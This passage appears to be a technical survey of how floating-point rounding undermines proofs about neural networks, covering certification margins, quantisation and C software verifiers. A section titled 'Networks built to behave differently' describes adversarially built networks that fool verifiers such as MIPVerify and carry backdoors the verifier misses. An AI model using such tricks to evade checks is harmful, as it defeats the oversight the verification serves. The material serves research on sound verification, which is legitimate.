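1. 2^24 + 1 lies between two neighbouring binary32 numbers, which gives the interval [2^24, 2^24 + 2].
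2. Subtracting 2^24 gives [0, 2].

This interval contains both the exact value and the program's answer. If the analysis subtracts first, it gets [0, 0], and adding 1 gives [1, 1] without any rounding. The second interval is narrower and theoretically sound, because it contains the exact value, but it does not contain 0, which is what the program returns.

Szász and colleagues prove the general version of both results. Their Proposition 6.1 shows that interval bounds are practically sound if the analysis follows the program's own summation order. At each step, the processor rounds the exact result to a nearby number, while the analysis rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the processor's number can't fall outside the limits. The next step starts from numbers inside their limits, so the same argument applies at every step up to the output. Proposition 6.2 covers programs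 whose summation order is unknown or varies. For these programs, the argument fails at the first sum, and the bounds may not contain the program's output.

The number format also matters. An analysis in binary64 represents 2^24 + 1 exactly and returns [1, 1] in either order, so its result doesn't cover a program that runs in binary32.

There are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers, and a unit in a large network may add thousands, so analysing every order separately is infeasible. A practical method needs either a known order or a bound that holds for all orders.

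### Networks built to behave differently

Training is unlikely to produce weights that cancel as neatly as 2^24 and −2^24, but an attacker can choose them. Szász and colleagues altered a network for MNIST, a standard set of small handwritten-digit images, so that its behaviour depended on the number format or on the summation order. In the number-format case, the network classified 98.11% of the images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other. Guessing among ten digits would be right about 10% of the time, so the network was systematically giving wrong labels at the second precision.

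The arithmetic is the same as in the short sum. If an expression equals 1 in one environment and 0 in another, the difference is as large as an ordinary signal inside a network and can affect later layers in the same way. In the real-valued model, the expression always has the same value, so a verifier that uses this model checks only one of the two behaviours.

The experiments covered PyTorch and Flux, a machine-learning library for the Julia language, on both CPUs and GPUs, and varied the batch size (the number of inputs processed together). Every verifier that Szász and colleagues tested missed both the number-format case and the hardest summation-order case. Ordinary testing would immediately reveal an accuracy of 0.11%, but only if the tests ran in the same environment as the final product.

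Szász and colleagues show that a proof about the real-valued model gives no protection against a supplier who wants to deceive the verifier. They offer no remedy. An adversary constructed all of these networks, so the results do not show how often proofs fail for networks trained in good faith.

Some of the same researchers had earlier attacked a different weak point, the verifier's own arithmetic. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi et al., 2021) targeted MIPVerify, which is meant to decide every question about a network's robustness. MIPVerify turns each question into an optimisation problem with linear constraints and some whole-number variables, then passes it to a general-purpose solver. Although the network and the solver both used binary64, the network added its terms in an order that preserved a small but decisive number, while the solver, whose order of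 addition is hard to control, lost it.

MIPVerify therefore reported that all valid inputs had the same label, although some belonged to another class. Zombori and colleagues got this result with all three solvers they tried, for all 8,500 settings of the network's two parameters. The simplest version of the network contains suspiciously large weights. With a less conspicuous version, all three solvers still gave the wrong result in at least 92% of cases at the least favourable setting and in every case at the others. The method can also add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input pattern triggers, to an existing network without the verifier detecting it.

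In this attack the deployed network matched the real-valued model and the verifier was wrong about both, so MIPVerify was not even theoretically sound. Szász and colleagues point out that sound verifiers that propagate bounds don't have this weakness. Even those verifiers give wrong results for the networks Szász and colleagues built, because the bounds are correct for the real-valued model but the deployed network departs from it.

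Zombori and colleagues propose perturbing the weights very slightly as a simple defence. They expect it to stop this attack but not others, and conjecture that an attacker could exploit any fixed order of addition.

### Attacks on ordinary weights

An attacker who can only choose the inputs has a harder task. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used a standard method for making networks robust to train one small network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They then used MIPVerify to check whether changing each pixel by at most ε could change the label, with ε set to 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1.

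For most images, the correct label's score exceeds the others by far more than any rounding error. Jia and Rinard therefore darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust. They then searched for a permitted change to the darker image that nearly changed the label, and tried small random adjustments to it. As rounding errors accumulate, such adjustments make the output fluctuate irregularly, and sometimes a fluctuation was large enough to change the label even though MIPVerify had declared the image robust.

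They repeated the search using five convolution methods available in PyTorch. A convolution applies the same small filter at many positions in an image. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of 32 images for each method.

| Convolution routine | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, PyTorch's default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
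| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

Of the 320 attempts, 82 succeeded. The Winograd routine, which rearranges the calculation to run faster but has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of them. The same proof about the same weights was therefore much easier to contradict with one routine than with another, even on a single GPU.

Verifiers that use looser bounds are harder to fool in this way. CROWN, which can fail to prove a true property, verified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. Its looseness acted as an accidental safety margin, but that margin is not guaranteed. When Jia and Rinard also chose the weights, they fooled CROWN with all five routines.

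Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for similar failures in a certifier that computes in exact arithmetic and has a formal correctness proof. The proof assumes the network also runs in exact arithmetic. Murray tested three networks with ordinary weights, for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST (small images of clothing). When any binary32 inputs were allowed, the search found false certificates for all three networks, but only for perturbations between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6, far below anything of practical interest.

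A second search used real test images, ordinary 8-bit pixel values and the standard perturbation sizes, from 0.141 to 0.3, and found no false certificates. This doesn't prove that there are none, but it suggests that rounding rarely invalidates a certificate for an ordinary network and image. This is because rounding errors in these networks happen to be small, which the certifier never checks.

Murray altered the weights so that the last hidden layer produced very large values that cancel in the output layer. This has almost no effect on the result in real arithmetic, but in binary32 the cancellation leaves rounding errors. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still declared 9,549 of the 10,000 test images robust. For 24 of those images, the search found another image within the certified distance that the network labeled differently. The search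 also refuted 204 certificates for Fashion MNIST (2.5% of those issued) and 370 for CIFAR-10 (7.9%).

### Variation between machines and between runs

Results also vary without an attacker. In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023) ran the same networks on the same images on 75 platforms and found that the outputs differed between platforms and, on some platforms, between runs. On CPUs, the main cause appeared to be differences in the use of SIMD instructions, which process several numbers at once and so change how a program groups the terms of a sum. On GPUs, it was the software's choice of convolution algorithm at run time.

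These deviations are usually tiny, and a tiny deviation can change a label only when two labels are almost tied. Schlögl and colleagues found that two Intel processors labelled an image as a shirt with a confidence of 0.98742348, while an AMD processor gave the same label with 0.98742346. They then searched for an input where the deviation would change the label. For that input, the Intel processors returned "shirt" with a confidence of 0.50000011, and the AMD processor returned "coat" with 0.49999996.

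Language models run into near-ties more often because they generate text as a series of short pieces called tokens, choosing one after another. Each token becomes part of the input for the next. Even if the program always picks the most probable token, a small rounding difference between two runs can reverse the order of two close candidates, and the rest of the text can then differ.

Users often notice that a model gives different answers to the same question even with random sampling switched off. People commonly attribute this to GPUs adding numbers in an unpredictable order, but He and Thinking Machines Lab argued in 2025 that this explanation is incomplete. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) summarises their argument. Individual kernels can be deterministic for inputs of a fixed shape, but the server batches each request with others that arrive at about the same time, and a different batch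 size can lead the software to split a sum differently.

*God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) gives an example from the code of a kernel for attention, the operation that lets a model combine information from different tokens. The batch size affects two intermediate quantities that determine how many parts the kernel splits the work into, and that number determines which stretches of memory each part adds up. The kernel can therefore group the additions differently for two identical requests if other people's requests change the batch size. Additions with no fixed order, which can vary even within a fixed batch, are uncommon when current language models generate text.

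Mixture-of-experts models can depend on the batch in another way. They send each token to only a few subnetworks, called experts, which have limited capacity. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the choice of expert for a token can therefore depend on other sequences in the batch. In the terms of Szász and colleagues, the environment E then includes other users' requests, which nobody can know when the proof is written.

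The size of the variation depends heavily on the number format. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports tests of four language models with seven or eight billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits, the probability of the top-ranked token had a standard deviation of about 0.003 to 0.006 on one set of mathematics problems with batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32.

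In runs on two and four GPUs, instability was roughly five to eleven times greater with bfloat16 than with binary16, the 16-bit IEEE format. This is about what one would expect, because bfloat16 has eight significant binary digits instead of eleven, which makes each rounding error up to eight times as large.

The text can vary even when the model's internal values change little. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) examines probes, small classifiers that take those values as input, for example to detect unsafe requests. It reports that batch size barely changes the values while the model processes the prompt, in agreement with earlier work.

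### Fixing the order and the format

The most direct remedy is to keep the environment from varying. Batch-invariant kernels add numbers in the same order regardless of what else is in the batch. According to *DiFR*, they produce identical results whenever the model, implementation and device stay the same. An auditor can then rerun a request and require exact equality instead of choosing a tolerance.

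The main drawback of a kernel that always divides a sum the same way is lost speed, because different divisions suit different input sizes. *LLM-42* (2026) describes one technique kernels use to adapt, split-K, which divides a long sum among parallel workers and so changes the order in which the partial results are added. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against deterministic inference more generally, accepts that systems with custom kernels can produce identical outputs bit for bit, "but not without cost".

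A proof can fail even for a program with repeatable results, because the program can return the same wrong answer every time. To benefit from Proposition 6.1, the verifier must also use the program's fixed order and number format, and the proof then covers only programs that use them. Jia and Rinard note that switching to Winograd convolution or to bfloat16 would either invalidate the guarantee or require a change to the analysis. They recommend stating which implementations a sound verifier's results cover.

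How difficult it is to determine the order of additions depends on how the network runs. In standalone generated C, the source code shows the order, although an optimising compiler may still change it. In an inference engine, the kernels determine the order. Swapping TensorFlow Lite Micro's reference kernels for optimised ones, for instance, can invalidate a proof that followed the reference order, even though the model file stays the same. On a GPU, the library may choose the order at run time.

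Jia and Rinard warn that a real-valued proof does not guarantee the running program's robustness even if it leaves a margin for error, for instance by verifying a network for changes of 0.1 per pixel and claiming robustness only for 0.09999. Nobody has shown that the error is smaller than this margin, and someone who controls the weights can make the error exceed it.

### A proved margin for rounding error

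A margin is reliable if it comes with a proof that the rounding error can't exceed it. Murray developed such a margin for Lipschitz-based certification. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than L × d. For the |x1 − x2| network, L is √2, or about 1.41. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever the network's output exceeds 1. For the input (5, 3) the output is 2, which is 1 above the threshold, so the alarm stays on for every input less than 1/√2, or about 0.7, away from (5, 3).

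In a classifier, the margin is the difference between the highest score and another label's score. The certifier uses the weights to compute a Lipschitz constant L for this difference, and certifies the input as robust to perturbations of size ε if the margin exceeds L × ε for every other label. This takes a small calculation per input. The certifier can reject inputs that are robust, because L describes the worst case over all inputs.

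Rounding invalidates a proof that relies on a Lipschitz constant, because the running program has no useful one. Consider a binary32 program that adds 2^24 to its input. It returns 2^24 for an input of 1 and 2^24 + 2 for the next larger binary32 number, about 1.0000001, so increasing the input by about a ten-millionth increases the output by 2.

Murray's solution is to apply the Lipschitz constant only to the real-valued model and to bound the distance between the model and the program separately. For an input x and any other input x′ within ε of it, the argument goes as follows:

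1. The program reports a margin at x. The real-valued margin at x is lower by at most E_centre, a bound on the rounding error at that point.
2. Moving from x to x′ lowers the real-valued margin by at most L × ε.
3. The program's margin at x′ is lower than the real-valued one by at most E_ball, a bound on the rounding error anywhere within ε of x.

The program therefore gives x′ the same label if, for every other label,

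```
margin at x  −  L × ε  −  (E_centre + E_ball)  >  0
```

The two error bounds build on a classical result about sums of products. If a program adds n products and no underflow or overflow occurs, the error is at most γ_n times the sum of the products' absolute values, where γ_n = (1 + u)^n − 1. Here u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, 2^−24 in binary32. Murray adds a small term for underflow and checks separately that no overflow can occur.

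This bound holds for every summation order, so it covers the program even when the order is unknown. The bound is loose: for 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, it allows an error of about 6, while adding from left to right gives an error of only 1. It is large precisely when large numbers cancel, which is what the attacks rely on.

Errors also pass from one layer to the next. If the error in one layer's output is at most D, the error in the next layer's output is at most α × D + β, where α limits how much the next layer can amplify the existing error and β limits the new error it adds. Applying this formula layer by layer gives a bound on the error in the network's output.

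Because this method always subtracts something from the margin, it certifies fewer inputs than the real-valued version. A developer can recover some of the lost inputs before deployment by also running the network in binary64. Murray measures the deviation between the two runs and adds a proved bound on the much smaller error of the binary64 run. The binary64 run also gives tighter limits on the size of the values inside the network. The table shows the share of test inputs that each method certified for networks running in binary32. HIGGS is a physics data set, and the two EMNIST networks recognise handwritten characters.

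| Network | Real arithmetic assumed | With proved margin | With margin tightened by measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The loss is small except on CIFAR-10, a difference Murray attributes to the task. The network's size can't explain it, because the EMNIST network with 62 classes has the same architecture and lost only 1.2 percentage points. Rounding error grows with the size of the input, and CIFAR-10 images, as vectors, are very large compared with the perturbations. The bounds have to allow for errors in proportion to the whole image, while L × ε grows only with the perturbation.

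On the networks with altered weights, the new certifier certified no images as robust, so it rejected every false certificate that the earlier search had found. It also rejected any images that were in fact robust, because the possible error was too large for it to distinguish them from images that were not.

The certifier took at most about 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after a one-off calculation for each network that took between 5 seconds and a little over 3 minutes. Murray compared it with ERAN, the only other public verifier known to him that accounts for floating-point execution in networks of this size. ERAN's standard binary32 configuration certified almost no images on four of the five image networks. A more lenient version, which undercounts some rounding errors, still lost between 30% and 99% of its correctly classified, certified images on those four. Before rounding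 was included, ERAN did better than Murray's method on CIFAR-10, though for a smaller set of permitted perturbations. It lost that lead once rounding was included.

The guarantee applies to fully connected ReLU networks on machines that follow the IEEE rules and round each operation individually. It doesn't yet cover fused operators, hardware-specific kernels or reduced-precision accelerators. The guarantee also depends on how the software handles numbers very close to zero. Murray ran the networks with the Python library NumPy because TensorFlow's binary32 code replaces these numbers with zero, which requires slightly different constants in the theory.

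The certifier's own code may also fail to match the mathematics it implements. Murray checked the mathematics with Rocq, a program that verifies formal proofs, but the certifier's roughly 2,000 lines of Python have no such proof. Part of the code exactly reproduces the outputs of an earlier, formally verified certifier, which is good evidence that this part is correct. For the newer parts, users have to rely on the author's audit.

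The method certifies nothing in binary16, where u is 2^−11. For the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, γ_n is then about 3.5, so the permitted error is larger than the sum of the absolute values. In binary32, γ_n for the same image is about 0.0002. ERAN's more lenient version also certified nothing in binary16. Many accelerators multiply binary16 numbers but add the products in binary32, and Murray suggests that modelling this could make useful proofs possible for such hardware.

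### Fixed-point and quantised networks

Another remedy is to avoid floating-point arithmetic. A fixed-point program stores numbers as integers with an agreed scale. With eight fractional binary digits, for example, it stores 1.5 as 384, because 384/256 = 1.5. Adding such numbers is integer addition, which is exact and gives the same result in any order as long as nothing overflows. The program rounds when it shortens a number, for instance after a multiplication. If it rounds to the nearest multiple of 1/256, each rounding introduces an error of at most 1/512, however large the number is.

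Errors in fixed-point arithmetic are fairly easy to add up, but a developer still has to choose how many bits each operation gets. Using too few makes the error too large, while using too many wastes time or hardware. Lohar and colleagues (2023), in *Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks*, automate this choice and keep the program's error within a bound the developer sets.

For a network that controls a machine, it isn't obvious what that bound should be. In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) first prove that the whole control system remains safe even if the controller's commands are off by up to a certain amount. They then produce fixed-point code whose error stays below that amount. The proof about the mathematical model carries over to the code because it already allows for the difference between them.

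Jia and Rinard describe a way to eliminate floating-point error. Suppose every weight and every value entering a layer is a multiple of 1/16. Each product is then a multiple of 1/256, and so is their sum. If the program's floating-point result is off by less than 1/512, rounding it to the nearest multiple of 1/256 gives the exact answer. Different machines can add the products in different orders and still get the same answer. The spacing between multiples must be large enough compared with the largest possible error, which restricts the weights and values the network can use.

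Limiting a network to such a grid is a form of quantisation, so a proof about the original network doesn't automatically apply to the quantised one. It may not even apply to a version with more bits. For example, suppose a unit computes y = 0.3 × x1 − 0.2 × x2, where the inputs are whole numbers from 1 to 10 and x1 is at least x2. The specification requires y to be positive. The table shows the effect of rounding the two weights to different numbers of fractional binary digits.

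| Fractional digits | 0.3 becomes | 0.2 becomes | y for x1 = x2 = 1 | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Holds |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Holds |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | Fails |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | Fails |
| 4 | 0.3125 | 0.1875 | 0.125 | Holds |

The property holds with one digit, fails with two and three, and holds again with four. *How Many Bits Does It Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) shows that adding bits can likewise make a quantized neural network gain or lose robustness. Each bit-width therefore needs its own proof, which has to model the integer arithmetic that the program performs.

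The arithmetic in a quantized network depends on the implementation as well as on the number of bits. One program may round 2.5 to 2 and another to 3. When a result is too large for its format, one program may replace it with the largest available number and another may wrap around to a negative one. A proof for an 8-bit network therefore has to specify these rules, and it may not hold for an engine that follows different ones.

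Quantisation can make exact proofs possible. In the extreme case, a binarised network, weights and activations have only two possible values, and Jia and Rinard report that verifiers for such networks are both sound and complete. For less extreme formats, tools such as QNNVerifier translate the quantised network into C and use a software verifier, but according to Murray, these software verifiers still work only on small networks. FMIPVerify, which accounts for floating-point rounding with an optimisation solver, has results only for small networks on images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels.

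Differential verification avoids proving the property from scratch for the quantised network. It bounds the difference between the original network and its quantised version over a region of inputs. If the original satisfies the specification by more than that bound, the quantised version satisfies it too. But the differential verifiers that Murray cites assume that both versions run in real arithmetic, so they account for the change in the weights but not for the rounding that happens when either program runs.

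## Can a software verifier prove properties of a network from its C code?

It can, but so far only for very small networks. A software verifier follows the program's own arithmetic, so its proofs already include rounding errors and need no extra margin for them. This precision takes a lot of computation, and current tools often run out of time on networks with a few hundred weights. Several of them also return wrong answers.

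### From C code to a formula

Verification usually starts from standalone generated C. Manino and colleagues used two generators intended for microcontrollers: onnx2c, which reads ONNX files, and keras2c, which reads Keras models. Manino, Menezes and colleagues (2023) explain in *NeuroCodeBench* that PyTorch and TensorFlow mix several languages in a way that suits testing but not automated proof. The generated code also fixes the order of additions, which an ONNX file does not specify.

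Someone then has to write a harness, a short main program that states the specification. Here is one for the |x1 − x2| network, with the function names used in SV-COMP, the annual competition for software verifiers:

```c
int main() {
    float x1 = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
    float x2 = __VERIFIER_nondet_float();
    __VERIFIER_assume(x1 >= -100.0f && x1 <= 100.0f);
    __VERIFIER_assume(x2 >= -100.0f && x2 <= 100.0f);
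    float y = net(x1, x2);
    if (!(y >= 0.0f && y <= 200.0f)) reach_error();
    return 0;
}
```

The first two lines make the inputs nondeterministic, so each can be any binary32 value. The two assumptions are the precondition, and the verifier ignores every run that violates them. It then determines whether any remaining run can reach `reach_error`. Comparisons with NaN are false, so the assumptions exclude NaN inputs, and the `!` in the last condition makes a NaN output count as an error.

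One common way to decide this is bounded model checking, which turns the whole program into a single logical formula:

1. The tool unrolls each loop by copying its body once per iteration. This only works up to some limit, but in generated network code the layer sizes are constants, so the limit can cover the complete program.
2. It gives every assignment its own variable, which turns the program into a list of equations.
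3. It adds the precondition and the opposite of the postcondition.
4. It represents every binary32 number as 32 bits, and every arithmetic operation as a logic circuit that rounds as the IEEE standard prescribes.
5. A solver searches for bits that satisfy everything at once.

Before the translation into bits, the formula for the example is roughly this:

```
d1 = round(x1 − x2)
d2 = round(x2 − x1)
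h1 = d1 if d1 > 0, otherwise 0
h2 = d2 if d2 > 0, otherwise 0
y  = round(h1 + h2)
−100 ≤ x1 ≤ 100  and  −100 ≤ x2 ≤ 100
not (0 ≤ y ≤ 200)
```

Any solution is a counterexample, which a developer can check by running the program on those inputs. If the solver shows that no solution exists, the property holds for every pair of binary32 inputs in the range. Here there is no solution because the exact difference is at most 200, and rounding can't push it past 200, which is itself a binary32 number.

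The same harness exposes the doubled weights that the conventional code checks missed. With h2 = ReLU(2(x2 − x1)), the inputs x1 = −100 and x2 = 100 give 400, which violates the postcondition. But the other faulty network, ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), would pass because its output stays between 0 and 200. Changing the last condition to `if (y != fabsf(x1 - x2)) reach_error();` would catch it.

### Exact search or cheap bounds

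Abstract interpretation is the main alternative to this kind of search. It replaces a variable's exact values with a description that covers all of them. In interval analysis, its simplest form, that description is a range. A tool can process a loop without unrolling it by widening the intervals until another iteration no longer changes them. This takes little time even for large programs, and the result is sound for the running program if the tool accounts for each rounding.

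However, the tool may fail to prove a true property. For example, interval analysis can't prove the limit of 200 for the |x1 − x2| network, because the lowest limit it can establish is 400. It can't refute the limit of 200 either, because its interval may include values the program never returns. More elaborate descriptions that record relations between variables lose less information but take longer to compute.

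A bounded model checker keeps all those relations, so in principle it can settle every such question and return a concrete counterexample when the property fails. But in the worst case, the solver's work grows exponentially with the size of the formula. Manino and colleagues note that many current verifiers combine several techniques, so the tools are less distinct than the methods.

### SoftSign in binary32

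SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), which never decreases over the real numbers, shows why the bit-level detail can matter. Manino and colleagues turn this property into a verification task by asserting, for finite inputs, that x2 ≥ x1 implies softsign(x2) ≥ softsign(x1):

```c
float softsign(float x) { return x / (fabsf(x) + 1.0f); }
```

The assertion fails in binary32. Neighbouring binary32 numbers are 2^−20 (about 0.00000095) apart just below 16 and twice as far apart just above it, so adding 1 to a number slightly larger than 15 often gives a result that binary32 can't represent exactly. The table traces the program on five neighbouring inputs.

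| x | \|x\| + 1 after rounding | Program's result |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 0.9375 |
| 15.00000095 | 16 | 0.93750006 |
| 15.00000191 | 16.00000191 | 0.9375 |
| 15.00000286 | 16.00000381 | 0.93749994 |
| 15.00000381 | 16.00000381 | 0.9375 |

When x is 15.00000286, the exact value of |x| + 1 lies halfway between two binary32 numbers, and the processor rounds it up. The divisor is then slightly too large, so the quotient is slightly too small. Between 15 and 15.00000286, the true SoftSign rises by about 10^−8, while the program's result falls by about 6 × 10^−8.

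A bounded model checker can find this pair because its formula includes the rounding of both the addition and the division. Interval analysis produces bounds too wide to show which of two outputs is larger. For x between 0 and 100, it divides the range 0 to 100 by the range 1 to 101 and gets a range of 0 to 100 for SoftSign, which is always below 1.

This failure comes from the specification as much as from the code. Each of the program's results is within about 1.2 × 10^−7 of the true value, so an assertion that tolerated a drop of one millionth would hold. Whether a tiny drop in one unit can lead to a wrong output depends on the rest of the network, so finding out requires analyzing the whole network.

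### A benchmark with known answers

Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench, a collection of C programs with known answers, to make it easier to judge whether a verifier's answers are correct. Version 1.0, from 2023, contained 607 tasks and 32 networks. All six software verifiers they tried gave many incorrect answers relative to the number of correct ones.

Version 2.0 has 912 tasks. The property holds in 450 of them, which makes the program "safe", and the other 462 have a counterexample. Manino and colleagues kept the two groups close in size so that a tool can't do well by always giving the same answer. They established the true answers in several ways.

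They checked library functions and activation functions on every binary32 input, about 4.3 billion for a function of one variable. They did the same for a set of networks that approximate a polynomial, since those networks have only one input.

Other answers follow from how they built the network. For instance, they encoded logical formulas as ReLU networks. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) equals 1 exactly when a or b is 1. A network combining such pieces can produce a certain output only if the formula has a solution. They built some formulas around a chosen solution and derived others from a contradiction, so they knew each answer in advance. These are called the SAT networks below, after the satisfiability problem.

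Hopfield networks restore a corrupted pattern of 1s and −1s. Raising an input should never lower their output, so running the lowest and highest inputs gives the limits for all the others. In the Lipschitz-bounded networks, the output can't change faster than the input, so one known output limits the outputs for nearby inputs. For the unsafe tasks in this set, ten million random inputs showed how high the output could go.

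The last two sets come from the 2022 edition of VNN-COMP, the competition for network verifiers. One contains networks that estimate probability densities, and the other contains controllers trained by reinforcement learning for tasks such as docking a spacecraft. Manino and colleagues converted these networks to C and ran the counterexamples that the network verifiers had found. Of 208 unsafe properties, 206 had a counterexample that also worked in C, and the researchers dropped the other two properties.

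For ordinary networks like these, nearly every known violation in the real-valued model also occurs in the binary32 program. The results are weaker evidence about violations that exist only in the C code, because the network verifiers did not search for those.

Some of the "safe" labels are less certain than the rest. The 125 labels from VNN-COMP rely on proofs over real numbers, which rounding could invalidate, though none of the tools later contradicted any of them. Every label for a program with library calls assumes that the library rounds correctly. The argument for the Hopfield networks requires every step to be non-decreasing, but some of these networks use SoftSign, which in binary32 sometimes decreases as its input increases.

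The harnesses can also be wrong. In version 1.0 of the benchmark, two harnesses had limits with a missing exponent, so no input satisfied the precondition and any property would have held. Two others had a reversed inequality. The verification community found these mistakes while preparing the benchmark for SV-COMP, but a developer writing a harness for a single product has no such community to check it.

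### What eight verifiers achieved

Manino and colleagues ran eight verifiers on version 2.0, using the settings each tool's developers had chosen for SV-COMP 2024. Each task was limited to 900 seconds of processor time and 15 GB of memory. On average, a tool answered 11% of the tasks correctly and 3% incorrectly, and reached no verdict on the rest.

| Tool | Correct "safe" | Correct "unsafe" | Wrong "safe" | Wrong "unsafe" | No verdict |
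|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAchecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

Results vary widely around the average. CBMC gave 371 correct answers, almost half of the total across all eight tools, and 121 incorrect ones, more than half of the total. ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no incorrect ones. The study was written entirely by people who help develop ESBMC, who say they treated it as an outside tool and made no changes to it for the experiments. The true answers don't depend on any of the eight tools.

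A developer can often expose a false alarm (a wrong "unsafe" verdict) by running the program on the reported inputs. CBMC and ESBMC provide these inputs in full, but Pinaka doesn't, so its 82 false alarms are harder to dismiss. No single run can reveal a false proof (a wrong "safe" verdict). PeSCo produced ten false proofs, all for the SAT networks.

According to *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026), the competition deducts 16 points for a false alarm and 32 for a false proof, and awards 2 for a correct proof. In many categories, the tool must also supply a witness, a record of its reasoning that a second program can check. The competition doesn't yet support such witnesses for correct programs in the floating-point category, so a proof there counts as correct if it agrees with the expected answer, which isn't available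 outside a competition.

A clean record is also weaker evidence when a tool has given few answers. DIVINE's nine correct answers out of nine could be luck, since random guessing between two outcomes would match them about once in 512 attempts. Luck can't explain ESBMC's 162 out of 162, but that record doesn't prove the tool is sound.

### Where the tools run out

Verifiers perform much worse as the programs grow from single functions and layers to whole networks. The table gives the share of tasks that an average tool answered correctly and incorrectly.

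| Category | Tasks | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| Library functions | 58 | 16% | 14% |
| Lipschitz-bounded networks | 108 | 9.8% | 0% |
| SAT networks | 96 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| Polynomial networks | 96 | 6.6% | 0% |
| Hopfield networks | 80 | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Reinforcement learning (VNN-COMP) | 296 | 3% | 0% |
| Probability density (VNN-COMP) | 35 | 0% | 0% |

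Even in the easiest category, the layers have only two to ten elements. CBMC solved 80 tasks on the reinforcement-learning controllers, and the other seven tools solved none.

The results for ESBMC show the limit more exactly. The smallest Lipschitz-bounded networks have hidden layers of four units and, by the paper's formula, between 69 and 77 parameters. ESBMC solved 10 of the 18 tasks for these networks. For wider networks, it solved only a few tasks, all of them unsafe, which one counterexample is enough to prove. Among the SAT networks, it solved all 12 tasks with five input variables, which have between 122 and 322 parameters, but only four of those with eight variables.

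The main reason is the size of the formula. A fully connected layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs has 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, and each becomes a circuit with its own rounding. Every ReLU adds a choice between two cases. To prove a program safe, the solver has to rule out every combination that could lead to a violation.

ESBMC ran out of time on 539 tasks and out of memory on 211. On the SAT networks, its memory use rose with the size of the network but dropped to almost nothing above roughly 6,000 parameters. Manino and colleagues suggest that on these larger networks the tool ran out of time while still working through the program, before it started the more memory-intensive work of solving the formula.

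Giving the tools more time might help less than expected. Almost all the incorrect answers came within the first few seconds, while the correct ones were spread over the full 15 minutes. Almost a third of the runs without a verdict also ended within seconds, which suggests that the tools rejected the program because of a feature they don't support.

Scale also limits the other kind of claim, that a program computes the trained function correctly. One way to prove this is to show that an optimised routine always gives the same result as a simple reference routine. Manino and colleagues cite earlier work in which software verifiers could not prove different matrix-multiplication algorithms equivalent for inputs larger than 10 × 10 × 10.

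### The mathematical library

ReLU needs only a comparison, but many other activation functions call C's mathematical library, `math.h`. TanH is available as `tanhf`, while the logistic function and softmax need exponentials. Normalisation layers need a square root. In NeuroCodeBench 2.0, 180 of the 912 tasks contain such calls.

To reason about a function call, a verifier needs to know what the call returns, which C doesn't fully specify. The IEEE 754 standard requires addition, multiplication, division and square root to be correctly rounded, so the result is the exact value rounded once. It only recommends that a language offer functions such as the exponential and sine, but a language that offers them must round them correctly to conform.

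The C99 standard leaves the accuracy of the basic operations and the library functions to the implementation. Two C libraries can therefore return different last digits for the same exponential, and a property of the network may hold with one library and fail with the other. The more recent C23 standard tries to bring `math.h` into line with IEEE 754.

When 2LS finds an unsupported function, it returns "unknown", while CPAchecker returns an error. CBMC usually treats the call as if it could return any value, sometimes within a sensible range.

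A verifier can easily raise false alarms when it assumes only that a math function's output lies within a certain range. For example, if the harness asserts that TanH never decreases, and the verifier assumes only that `tanhf` returns a value between −1 and 1, it can report a counterexample by assigning 0.5 to the smaller input and −0.5 to the larger one. No real library would produce those values. Manino and colleagues examined CBMC's counterexamples and found that most of its false alarms seemed to arise this way.

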